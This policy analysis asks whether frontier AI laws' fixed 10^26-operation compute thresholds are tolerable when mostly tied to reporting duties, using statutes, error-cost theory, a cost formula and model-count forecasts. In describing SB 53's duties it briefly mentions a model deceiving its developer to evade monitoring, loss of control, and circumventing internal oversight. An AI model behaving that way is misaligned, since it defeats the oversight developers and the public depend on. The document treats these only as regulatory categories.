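# Do Reporting-Only Duties Make an Over-Inclusive Fixed Compute Threshold Tolerable?

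## What a reporting-only duty is, and which AI laws use a fixed compute line

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks. The European Union adopted such rules in 2024 as part of its AI Act, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own since 2025. Lawmakers had rare but very large harms in mind, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

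All four laws use a compute threshold to determine which models they cover. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. The three American states use a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, meaning the figure is written into the statute and only the legislature can change it.

As computing gets cheaper and training budgets grow, a compute threshold that hardly any model exceeded in early 2025 may cover a great many by 2030, most of them well behind the best models of the day. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases its purpose does not require. One answer is that over-inclusion matters little if the law requires only disclosure, because an unnecessary disclosure takes some staff time, whereas a firm waiting for an unnecessary licence may lose a product. John Bailey makes a related case for disclosure in *Regulating the Frontier*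 (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Both arguments assume that the laws require only disclosure, which is mostly but not entirely true.

### Why legislators count operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, regardless of how fast they run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from Third Way, another Washington think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. In that comparison, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred trillion trillion moves.

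Legislators use training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the reasoning in *SB 53* (2025), their September 2025 analysis of the state's bill. They wrote that progress in AI has come mostly from "scaling", or putting more resources into training, so the frontier models at any moment are generally the ones that took the most computation.

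Compute also has practical advantages over a direct test of ability. A developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply, but it can't test a model's abilities before the model exists. Compute is also a single number that outsiders can estimate from the chips a company used and how long it ran them. It also rises with spending. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the committee that training at 10^26 is very expensive and so "it's a limited number of labs", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). His earlier bill, SB 1047, had paired the same figure with a training cost of more than $100 million.

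LawAI, a legal research group, told California's expert working group on frontier models that compute thresholds make an excellent initial filter, best used alongside exemptions, tiers and capability tests. Maldonado rates them lower. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026), she finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26-operation threshold, which dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, when no model on the market had reached it. She also points out that a developer can distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability for a fraction of the compute, and that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when answering questions, which a count of training operations leaves out.

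### Why a fixed number covers more models each year

The committee's analysis cites a projection from the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 that some models would use roughly 100 times as much training compute in 2026 as models did in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. That implies a hundredfold rise between 2026 and 2030, or a little over threefold a year. A training run that equalled the largest of 2026 would then be about one hundredth the size of the largest in 2030, but if it was above the fixed line of 10^26, the model would still count as a frontier model under the statute. Meanwhile, the price of a run that size falls, and more firms can afford one. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model past the line, in February 2025, and Maldonado cites projections that more than 200 models will be past it by 2030.

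Better training methods can also make a fixed threshold under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases the rule's purpose requires it to cover. If developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The committee's staff noted that the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm may decrease. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large, dated models while missing small, efficient ones, and making reporting inexpensive addresses only the first error.

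How over-inclusive the threshold is also depends on how one reads the law's purpose, and the California legislature's findings support two readings. The legislature wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and on that purpose a model two generations old should not be covered. But it also recorded that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, in which case more legislation might be needed. A model can still be dangerous after a better one exists, so someone concerned with absolute danger will see less over-inclusion than someone concerned with who is leading.

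### Reporting, safety mandates and licences

A reporting-only duty is a duty to publish or file information, with no approval needed and no safety standard to meet. Under the lower tier of California's law, for example, a developer releasing a covered model must post information such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. Officials cannot reject the posting on the grounds that the model seems too risky.

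A safety mandate requires or prohibits certain actions by the developer. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer can violate such a mandate even if it files all its paperwork correctly.

A licence goes further, because the activity is illegal until an authority approves it. In the United States, for example, a company may not operate a commercial nuclear reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed it. None of the four frontier AI laws requires a licence in this sense. New York and Illinois come close in form, since a large developer there may not operate a covered model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contact people,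 and neither statute requires the agency to assess the model before accepting the statement.

Licences, safety mandates, compulsory audits and shutdown powers are heavier duties than reporting. The same compute line can trigger any of them, so you can't tell from the number 10^26 which one applies.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and the other two state laws are modeled on it. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

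The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on more specific material), reinforcement learning (training by reward for good answers) or other material modification. So a developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has used 1.1 × 10^26 and is over the line, although neither stage would have crossed it alone. A start-up that lightly adapts somebody else's giant model seems not to be covered, because the Act defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the line. The wording leaves some room for dispute, since the count for the model itself includes the original run.

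A frontier developer must publish a transparency report each time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages, the forms of output (text, images and so on), the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers. A developer that already includes this information in a model card, the descriptive document companies commonly issue with a release, has complied.

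The developer must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must report the incident within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The developer also must not make materially false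 statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns.

A revenue screen, a second test based on a firm's size, separates this tier from a more demanding one. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. It does everything above and more:

- It writes and publishes a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act lists ten subjects, among them the capability thresholds the company uses, its use of outside assessors, its security for unreleased weights, and the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. The company reviews the framework every year and publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.
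- Its transparency reports add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risk from its own internal use of its models.

The duties so far all concern information. But the Act also obliges a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, and breaking the framework carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million, the same ceiling as for failing to publish. The duty to comply governs conduct, because a company whose framework promises a certain test before release has to run that test. In the committee's July 2025 account of the bill, the developer only had to write, implement and publish its protocol, so the explicit requirement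 to comply seems to have been added late, in a round of amendments that mostly loosened the bill.

A company largely determines how demanding its own compliance duty is. The state sets no minimum level of safety, and the committee's staff stressed that the bill prescribes no particular standards. A developer can write a modest framework and amend it, provided it publicly explains the change within a month. This duty is much less demanding than the SB 1047 approach, but it gives a firm a reason to promise less. Because of the duty, "reporting-only" accurately describes SB 53 only for developers below the revenue screen.

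The Act burdens those developers even less than its list of duties suggests, because its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $50 million in revenue that crosses the 10^26 threshold and never posts its seven items would break the law but face no civil penalty under it. Covering such a firm unnecessarily therefore burdens it little, but it is also less certain that the state will get the information.

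### How California's number came to be fixed

The version of SB 53 before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 would have used a compute threshold of 10^26 only until 1 January 2027, according to the committee's analysis (2025). After that, the Attorney General would define by regulation who was covered, and could revise the definition every year to keep up with technology and with national and international standards.

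The drafters limited this power. The Attorney General's definition was to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer developers, or developers significantly behind the frontier, were creating substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General was to report to the legislature with a proposal, and covering those developers would have required a new statute. The power was therefore nearly tailored to fixing over-inclusion, because the Attorney General could have raised the line as training budgets grew but could not have extended the law to smaller firms.

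By September the bill no longer contained it. The committee's staff listed its removal among several changes made to meet opposition concerns. Other changes on the list dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue screen from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the September hearing, Wiener said that the Attorney General would no longer have authority to issue regulations and that the Department of Technology would recommend changes to the legislature instead. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1.

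The department must report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its task is to advise whether and how to update three definitions, so that "frontier model" fits models at the frontier, "frontier developer" fits developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" fits well-resourced ones. The statute gives it five things to weigh:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and federal law. Where a federal definition exists, the department must align with it as far as the Act's purposes allow.
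2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. How early a developer can know that the law will cover it, ideally before training begins.
4. How simple the test is to apply.
5. Whether outsiders can verify the answer without relying on the developer.

The last three favour compute or something very similar. A test of dangerous capability would probably follow risk more closely, but a developer cannot run it before training, and an outsider would find it hard to check. The committee's staff nonetheless expected that the department might recommend capability-based criteria, which the statute does not rule out. The California Department of Technology took public comments on all three definitions until 1 June 2026.

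Whatever the recommendation, the threshold stays at 10^26 until the legislature votes to change it. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that likes the law's narrowness, argues in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the law's value will depend partly on whether California keeps updating the definition. California could have taken a middle course between fixing the figure and leaving it entirely to a regulator. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the common practice of putting a general definition in the statute and letting an agency issue and revise a more detailed one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that a regulator could easily do even this well, and proposes basing coverage on the characteristics of the company instead of the model. California's revenue screen is a small step in that direction.

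### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment added California's $500 million screen and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. It also dropped two features that Maldonado describes, a $100 million floor on the cost of compute and coverage of distilled models. The floor would have given New York a second check against over-inclusion as training became cheaper, though a fixed dollar figure also becomes outdated.

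The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. No clause lets the office change the 10^26 definition, so it can add reporting requirements but cannot reduce the number of companies that must meet them.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same core template as the other two laws. Unlike them, it requires every large frontier developer to pay an independent third party to audit its compliance each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that no other state had imposed this requirement. An audit is a heavier duty than reporting, but Illinois attached it to the same fixed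 compute line. The audits begin in 2028, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25, and its duties go beyond reporting. But crossing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, which the developer can try to rebut by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also change the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

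| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue screen | Main duties | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for most duties | All frontier developers: short transparency report, incident reports within 72 hours. Large ones: published framework and compliance with it, risk summaries, disclosure statement, share of the office's costs | The legislature. The office may recommend updates, in yearly reports from 2028 |
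| Illinois, SB 315 (phased in from 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for most duties | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The legislature. The state emergency management agency may recommend updates, in yearly reports from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a rebuttable presumption | None | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The European Commission, by delegated act |

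## The argument from error costs, stated and worked through

The claim that a crude compute line does little harm in a disclosure law applies an older idea about legal rules. A legislature can't foresee every case, so some over- and under-inclusion is unavoidable. How much harm this does depends largely on what the rule requires people to do.

### Why lawmakers accept crude rules

A textbook example comes from *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983), which compares the American rule then in force, barring pilots from flying commercial airliners after they turned sixty, with two alternatives. One would bar any pilot who posed an unreasonable risk of an accident. The other would use tables combining age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements. The age rule is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive, since it grounds many healthy pilots of sixty-one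 and may leave some unfit pilots of fifty-five in the air. But it is easy to understand, and the regulator needs only a birth certificate to enforce it. Under the "unreasonable risk" standard, pilots and inspectors would argue about what "unreasonable" means. The tables might sort pilots accurately but would be hard to use.

Diver compares such rules by adding up four costs, loosely adapted from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974): the cost of people failing to comply, the harm from over- and under-inclusion, the cost of making the rule (research and bargaining), and the cost of applying it. A rule that fits its purpose badly can still be the better choice if it is much cheaper to obey and enforce. Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) goes further and treats the bad fit as part of what a rule is, since a rule is a generalisation that officials follow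 even where it fails to serve its purpose.

Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, argues that refining a rule is most worthwhile when information costs little to obtain and the harm people cause varies widely. AI models meet only the second condition. Some may be far more dangerous than others, but finding out which takes specialists and a finished model. Kaplow adds that self-reporting tends to be efficient when regulated parties can learn about their own affairs at much lower cost than the government could, which describes AI developers fairly well.

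A compute threshold is close to the birthday rule. Developers can plan around it, and an agency can apply it without judging whether a model is dangerous. A fixed number also leaves officials no discretion over who is covered. In *Scoping and Definitions Comments*, written in their own names at LawAI, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) describe the fear that an agency free to revise a definition would stretch a law about extreme risks to cover ordinary chatbots. They think a clause stating the law's purpose could prevent this, but a number in the statute prevents it more simply. However, as Diver notes of rules in general, amending them is costly, and the losses from a bad fit continue in the meantime.

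Counting operations is harder than checking a birth certificate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should count the compute it used to generate synthetic training data, or the extra compute used when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. They expect companies to exploit such questions to stay just under the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo reply that compute use differs by orders of magnitude, so most developers will know which side they are on. That seems right for most runs, but less so for a company deliberately aiming for 9 × 10^25 operations.

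Diver's framework also implies that a crude rule suits some duties better than others. He argues that a rule's fit with its purpose should outweigh convenience when misclassifying somebody does great harm, and he gives the death penalty as an extreme case. Licensing is a milder one, because an applicant who is refused loses the earnings from the whole activity. He therefore expects people who draft licensing standards to care more about fit than people who draft ordinary prohibitions. Kaplow reaches a similar view because a licensing decision controls future conduct directly, which makes accuracy in each case more valuable. Neither was writing about AI, but by their reasoning a compute threshold that is good enough for a filing requirement may be far too crude for a licence.

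### The argument in four premises

Applied to a fixed threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, the argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Reporting costs each covered firm little.
2. Each extra report costs the agency little, and doesn't distract it from the reports that matter.
3. The duty attached to the line will remain a reporting duty.
4. A fixed line errs mainly by covering too much, and seldom misses a model that ought to report.

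If all four hold, the threshold's mistakes are mostly unnecessary reports, and the legislature gets the certainty of a fixed number for a small added burden. If a heavier duty is later attached to the same threshold, those mistakes are no longer minor. And if the threshold misses dangerous models, the light burden of reporting doesn't help, because the law doesn't require reports on those models.

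These claims come from different writers, several of whom reject at least one of them. Heim and Koessler (2024) develop the argument most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They reason that training compute predicts a model's loss (its error on the kind of data it learned from), that lower loss tends to mean greater ability, and that greater ability tends to mean greater risk. Each of these relationships is imperfect, so compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. Their general principle is that cruder measures should trigger less costly and less final duties. They therefore think compute should be an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look, and that capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a model needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and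 only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment.

This is a recommendation to keep duties light where compute alone triggers them, and legislatures may not follow it. A filter also needs a second stage. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a company whose model turns out to be safe can drop the precautions it took. Similarly, a developer in the EU can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a model past 10^26 operations remains a frontier model under the Act even if later tests show it to be harmless. Arnold and Bernardo suggest exempting a model that has added nothing to a given risk after months of deployment, or that has fallen out of use. Either exemption would reduce the number of needlessly covered models without changing the threshold.

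*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), from the state's expert working group, makes the fullest case that disclosure is cheap for firms. It argues that companies already produce much of the information for internal use and can publish it at relatively little cost. This is persuasive for a lab that has a safety team and regularly publishes model cards, but less so for a company crossing the threshold for the first time, which may have to produce the information from scratch.

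Another reason to expect a light burden, given in LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, is that anyone who can pay for a very large training run can afford some paperwork. That reason weakens as compute gets cheaper, and California's revenue screen partly substitutes for it.

**Cost to the agency.** Bommasani and colleagues expect incident reporting to be fairly cheap for government, because an agency mostly waits for reports to arrive. But they warn that reporting systems with over-broad criteria have made important information hard to find among the rest. They were discussing which incidents to report, and the same worry applies to which models to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that covering too many models could pull regulators' attention away from the most dangerous systems, which is especially serious for a government short of technical expertise. An agency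 can keep its costs near zero by leaving reports unread, but then the public gains little beyond what outsiders learn from the published ones.

Some advocates have tried to keep reporting duties light by setting separate compute thresholds for separate duties. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a proposal cited in LawAI's article, would have required developers of lower-compute models to register and run benchmarks. Only developers of higher-compute models would have needed a permit before training or release. A developer covered unnecessarily at the lower threshold would therefore have had to register and run benchmarks, but not get a permit. Arnold and Bernardo similarly suggest requiring some reports from smaller firms without requiring the same evaluations of them. SB 53's two tiers, by contrast, share one compute threshold. A legislature that wants to add a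 heavier duty can attach it to the 10^26 threshold already in the statute, as Illinois did when it added audits.

The claim that a fixed threshold mostly covers too much is the most doubtful of the four. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and it outperformed other frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini also beat many frontier models in both, and almost certainly fell below 10^26 operations. A few months later, the equally small o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects. They accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold set today, so the models it misses are likely to be small but highly capable.

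Arnold and Bernardo think a fixed threshold could well cover large models that have proved harmless and miss efficient ones that have not. California's revenue screen reduces the burden of over-inclusion, but it causes further misses by excusing a developer with modest revenue and a very capable model from publishing a safety framework. Bommasani and colleagues advised against thresholds based on general company characteristics because small developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models.

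### A formula and a worked example

The first three claims fit into one formula:

Cost of over-inclusion = N × (f + a) + D + q × N × H

- N is the number of models the law covers needlessly.
- f is the firm's reporting cost per model, and a is the agency's cost of handling it.
- D is the loss from diluted attention, when officials miss something important because they are busy with reports that don't matter.
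- q is the chance that a heavier duty later attaches to the same line.
- H is the cost of that heavier duty per model.

The claim that reporting is cheap for everyone means that f, a and D are small, and the claim that the duty will stay light means that q is close to zero. The formula leaves out missed models, which need a separate calculation, the number of missed models multiplied by what each missing report would have been worth.

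Suppose, for illustration, that N is 65, f is $100,000 and H is $10 million, and set a and D to zero for now. Reporting then costs 65 × $100,000, or $6.5 million. If the law required a licence from the start, the same 65 mistakes would cost 65 × $10 million, or $650 million. The threshold and its errors are the same in both cases, but licensing costs one hundred times as much, so someone could reasonably accept the errors under a reporting duty and oppose them under a licensing one.

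The result changes quickly once there is some chance of a heavier duty:

| Chance of a heavier duty (q) | Reporting cost | Expected cost of the heavier duty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.5 million | $0 | $6.5 million |
| 1% | $6.5 million | $6.5 million | $13 million |
| 5% | $6.5 million | $32.5 million | $39 million |
| 20% | $6.5 million | $130 million | $136.5 million |

If the heavier duty costs 100 times as much as reporting, a 1% chance that the law will later impose it doubles the expected cost of over-inclusion. At 5%, the expected cost of the heavier duty is five times the cost of reporting. Anyone who calls over-inclusion harmless because the law requires only reports must therefore be very sure that it will continue to require only reports.

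Ignoring D, the heavier duty accounts for more than half the cost whenever q is greater than (f + a) ÷ H. In the example, this break-even chance is $100,000 ÷ $10 million, or 1%. It doesn't depend on N, so it is the same for 20 needless models or 200. Forecasts of how many models will cross the threshold affect the total cost, but not whether most of it comes from the present duty or a possible later one. If reporting actually cost $1 million per model, the break-even chance would be 10%, so an opponent who thinks reporting is expensive has less reason to worry about a later duty.

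Setting D to zero was the most generous assumption. Suppose one report contains a warning that would have prevented a $1 billion loss, about the scale that counts as catastrophic under SB 53, and that 65 unnecessary reports raise the chance of officials overlooking it by 0.65 percentage points. The expected loss is $6.5 million, as much as all 65 firms together spend on reporting. D is also probably not proportional to N. Extra reports do almost no damage while the staff can read everything, but beyond that point each one reduces the time available for the others.

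Some of the formula's simplifications favour one side and some the other. A company bears some reporting costs only once. A developer with five covered models writes one safety framework, for example, so multiplying the full f by N overstates its burden. But the framework needs a review every year, and one year's f leaves out the later reviews. The chance q should count only cases where the legislature adds a licence without raising the threshold, because raising it would remove much of the problem. A heavier duty would also prevent some harm, which the formula leaves out because it counts only the costs for models that didn't need covering.

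A heavy duty tied to a compute threshold can also be tolerable. Heim and Koessler allow it when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies, which makes N small in the formula. Three needless licences at $10 million each would cost $30 million, which a legislature might accept for the sake of safety. Senator Wiener's point that few labs can afford to train at 10^26 is a defence of the same kind, and is separate from the claim that reporting is cheap. But under a fixed threshold, N grows as compute gets cheaper, whereas reporting might stay cheap.

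### Cheap reporting also supports a lower line

If unnecessary reports are so little burden, the same argument seems to support a threshold below 10^26. Heim and Koessler say that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, so lighter requirements should call for a lower one.

Requiring a report for a given model makes sense when the chance that the report proves useful, multiplied by its value if it does, exceeds the cost of producing and handling it. If a report costs $100,000 and a useful one is worth $10 million, the chance has to be above 1%. A licence that costs $10 million and prevents $100 million of harm when the model is dangerous is worth requiring only if the chance of danger is above 10%. As long as models trained with less compute are generally less dangerous, the 1% mark will fall at a lower compute figure than the 10% mark.

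By itself, the argument from cheapness sets no obvious lower limit on the threshold. LawAI's article notes that only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2017, whereas more than 200 had by the time it was written. If a legislature set its reporting threshold there, a thousand times below California's, and received 200 reports that were all unnecessary, they would cost $20 million at $100,000 each. That is about 3% of the $650 million cost of 65 unnecessary licences. Low reporting costs make 10^23 about as tolerable as 10^26, so they don't explain why a legislature should choose 10^26.

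LawAI's article itself opposes setting the threshold below the frontier for now, because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks and because covering more models burdens regulators as well as developers. Heim and Koessler compare three ranges as of mid-2024. A threshold between 10^26 and 10^27 would have covered only models beyond the frontier at the time, which are few and the most likely to surprise people, but it might have missed some dangerous ones. A threshold between 10^25 and 10^26 would have covered the frontier itself, letting governments check companies' claims about their models. A threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 would have given a wide margin of safety, but with the highest risk of over-inclusion and more reports for officials to verify.

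Since f is small by assumption, it is therefore mostly the agency's time, represented by a and D, that limits how low the threshold should go. The case for 10^26 over 10^25 in a reporting law depends on how many reports officials can use and how much they would learn from models a step behind the best, and neither consideration produces a round number.

The laws don't follow the principle either. The EU attaches heavier duties to its 10^25 threshold than California does to its higher threshold of 10^26. This is partly because the EU figure creates only a presumption, but probably more because California's figure comes from the 2023 executive order, which was aimed at future models.

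The same reasoning affects whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler distinguish better algorithms from cheaper hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, so a threshold meant to track danger should fall. Cheaper hardware lets more companies build a 10^26 model but doesn't change how dangerous that model is. The reason to raise the threshold in response to cheaper hardware is to reduce the burden on those companies and the regulator, and Heim and Koessler warn that raising it means accepting more risk.

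If reporting is cheap, sparing developers from it isn't worth much, so that is a weak reason to raise the threshold. Meanwhile, improving algorithms create pressure to lower it. The threshold could still rise, mainly if experience showed that models of a given size were harmless or if society became better at defending itself. Someone who defends the threshold because reporting is cheap therefore has no particular reason to want it fixed. The case for fixing it has to rest on the value of certainty and on distrust of agency discretion.

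### The objection that compute is the wrong test at any price

A critic could reject the whole calculation, arguing that if the threshold has nothing to do with danger, a light burden doesn't justify it. Diver's article gives the example of a rule that nobody whose surname ends in a vowel may be a pilot. The rule is clear and easy to apply, and it leaves officials no discretion, but it would be indefensible. If it only required those people to fill in a short form, it would be less harmful but no more sensible, because officials would learn nothing about safety from the forms and the people could fairly ask why they had been picked.

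Critics of the 10^26 threshold sometimes come close to saying that it is this kind of rule. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the number, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say no research shows that models above it are particularly likely to cause catastrophe.

The objection is correct about surnames, but it confuses an arbitrary cut-off with an arbitrary measure. Any cut-off on a continuous quantity will look arbitrary to somebody just above it. Arnold and Bernardo compare the choice of threshold to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. Nothing special happens at 66, but speed is still closely related to accidents. They add that training compute still matters for models that reason at length, because when two models use the same computing power to answer a question, the one with more training compute tends to do better. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves don't object to using a proxy, since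 the law does so all the time, but they argue that this one is getting worse.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous and that each report costs $100,000. A surname-style rule that picks 100 models at random will find one dangerous model on average. A compute line that picks 100 and finds eight is still wrong about the other 92. Reporting costs $10 million under either rule, which is $10 million per dangerous model found under the random rule and $1.25 million under the compute line. An over-inclusive test can be worth the money as long as it does clearly better than chance.

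That condition can stop holding even if large models remain more dangerous than small ones on average. Suppose training grows until 500 of the 1,000 models are above the same line, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. The share of reports that concern a dangerous model falls from 8% to under 2%, not far above the random rule's 1%, and finding each dangerous model now costs about $5.6 million. A fixed line can produce this result without any change in the relationship between compute and danger.

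## Forecasts and counts of how many models cross 10^26

How well a fixed threshold singles out risky models depends on how many and which models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the number for each year to the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, in early 2025, when hardly any model had passed 10^26. They were considering the EU's threshold and the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export-control rule that used 10^26, but their forecast is just as useful for judging the state laws.

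Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 and 165 above 10^25. However, figures Anthropic released in December 2026 suggest that outsiders have overestimated the compute of some leading models, and that several of them fall below 10^26.

### How Kumar and Manning made the forecast

Kumar and Manning started from a database of notable AI models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. A model qualifies if it meets any of five criteria, such as having more than 1,000 citations, costing more than $1 million to train, or attracting over a million users a month. About 450 entries include an estimate of training compute. Kumar and Manning used the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models take some months to be added.

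The forecast is based on projected computing power rather than a trend line through past model counts. It projects how much computing power the whole industry will use, sets aside a share for training, and calculates how many models of each size that share could train.

Kumar and Manning had two sources for the growth of total compute, and they disagreed. In Epoch's data, the compute developers used for training grew 6.3-fold a year. Dean forecast in 2024 that compute for all AI work would grow 3.4-fold a year, assuming that the number of AI chips grows 1.35-fold, their efficiency 1.65-fold, and the share of them doing AI work 1.5-fold. Kumar and Manning weighted Dean's figure three times as heavily as Epoch's, for an average of (3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4, or about 4.1-fold a year. They call this weighting subjective.

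They then assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to experiments and to running models for customers. If the total grows 4.1-fold a year, it will be about 280 times its 2024 level by 2028. Allowing for the smaller share, training compute in 2028 would be roughly 210 times what it was in 2024.

Dividing that compute among models of different sizes was easier, because the historical pattern was steady. From 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold size range used roughly ten times as much of the year's training compute as models in the range below. The largest model in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations. Models within a factor of ten of it used 90% of that year's training compute, and models between ten and a hundred times smaller used 8.6%. Kumar and Manning assumed that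 this pattern would continue.

They also had to guess what share of a year's training compute the largest run would take, and the number of models depends heavily on that share. Suppose the industry uses 10^28 operations for training in one year, 90% of them on models within a factor of ten of the largest, and that these models average 30% of the largest one's compute. If the largest run takes half of the total, it uses 5 × 10^27 operations, and the group has about six models. If the largest run takes only 5%, the models are ten times smaller and the group has about sixty.

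In Epoch's data, the largest run's share was 46% in 2020 (OpenAI's GPT-3) and 15% in 2022 (Google's Minerva). For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning drew the share from values mostly between 5% and 50%, centred on about 16%, because they expected more developers to train at the largest scale. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and reported the median and the range of the middle 90% of results.

### The results to 2028

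The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two columns of counts are cumulative through the end of each year, and the last column counts only that year's releases.

| Year | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 45 (32–64) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 24 (12–38) | 77 (51–119) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 117 (76–201) | 16 (7–31) |
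| 2028 | 81 (45–148) | 165 (103–306) | 15 (7–35) |

In the median forecasts, the number of models that newly cross 10^26 rises each year, from 7 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. If that number kept growing at the same pace, about 175 models would have crossed by the end of 2030, a little below the more than 200 that Maldonado cites. The cumulative total grows more slowly than an exponential, though, since it more than triples in 2026 but rises by only about 70% in 2028.

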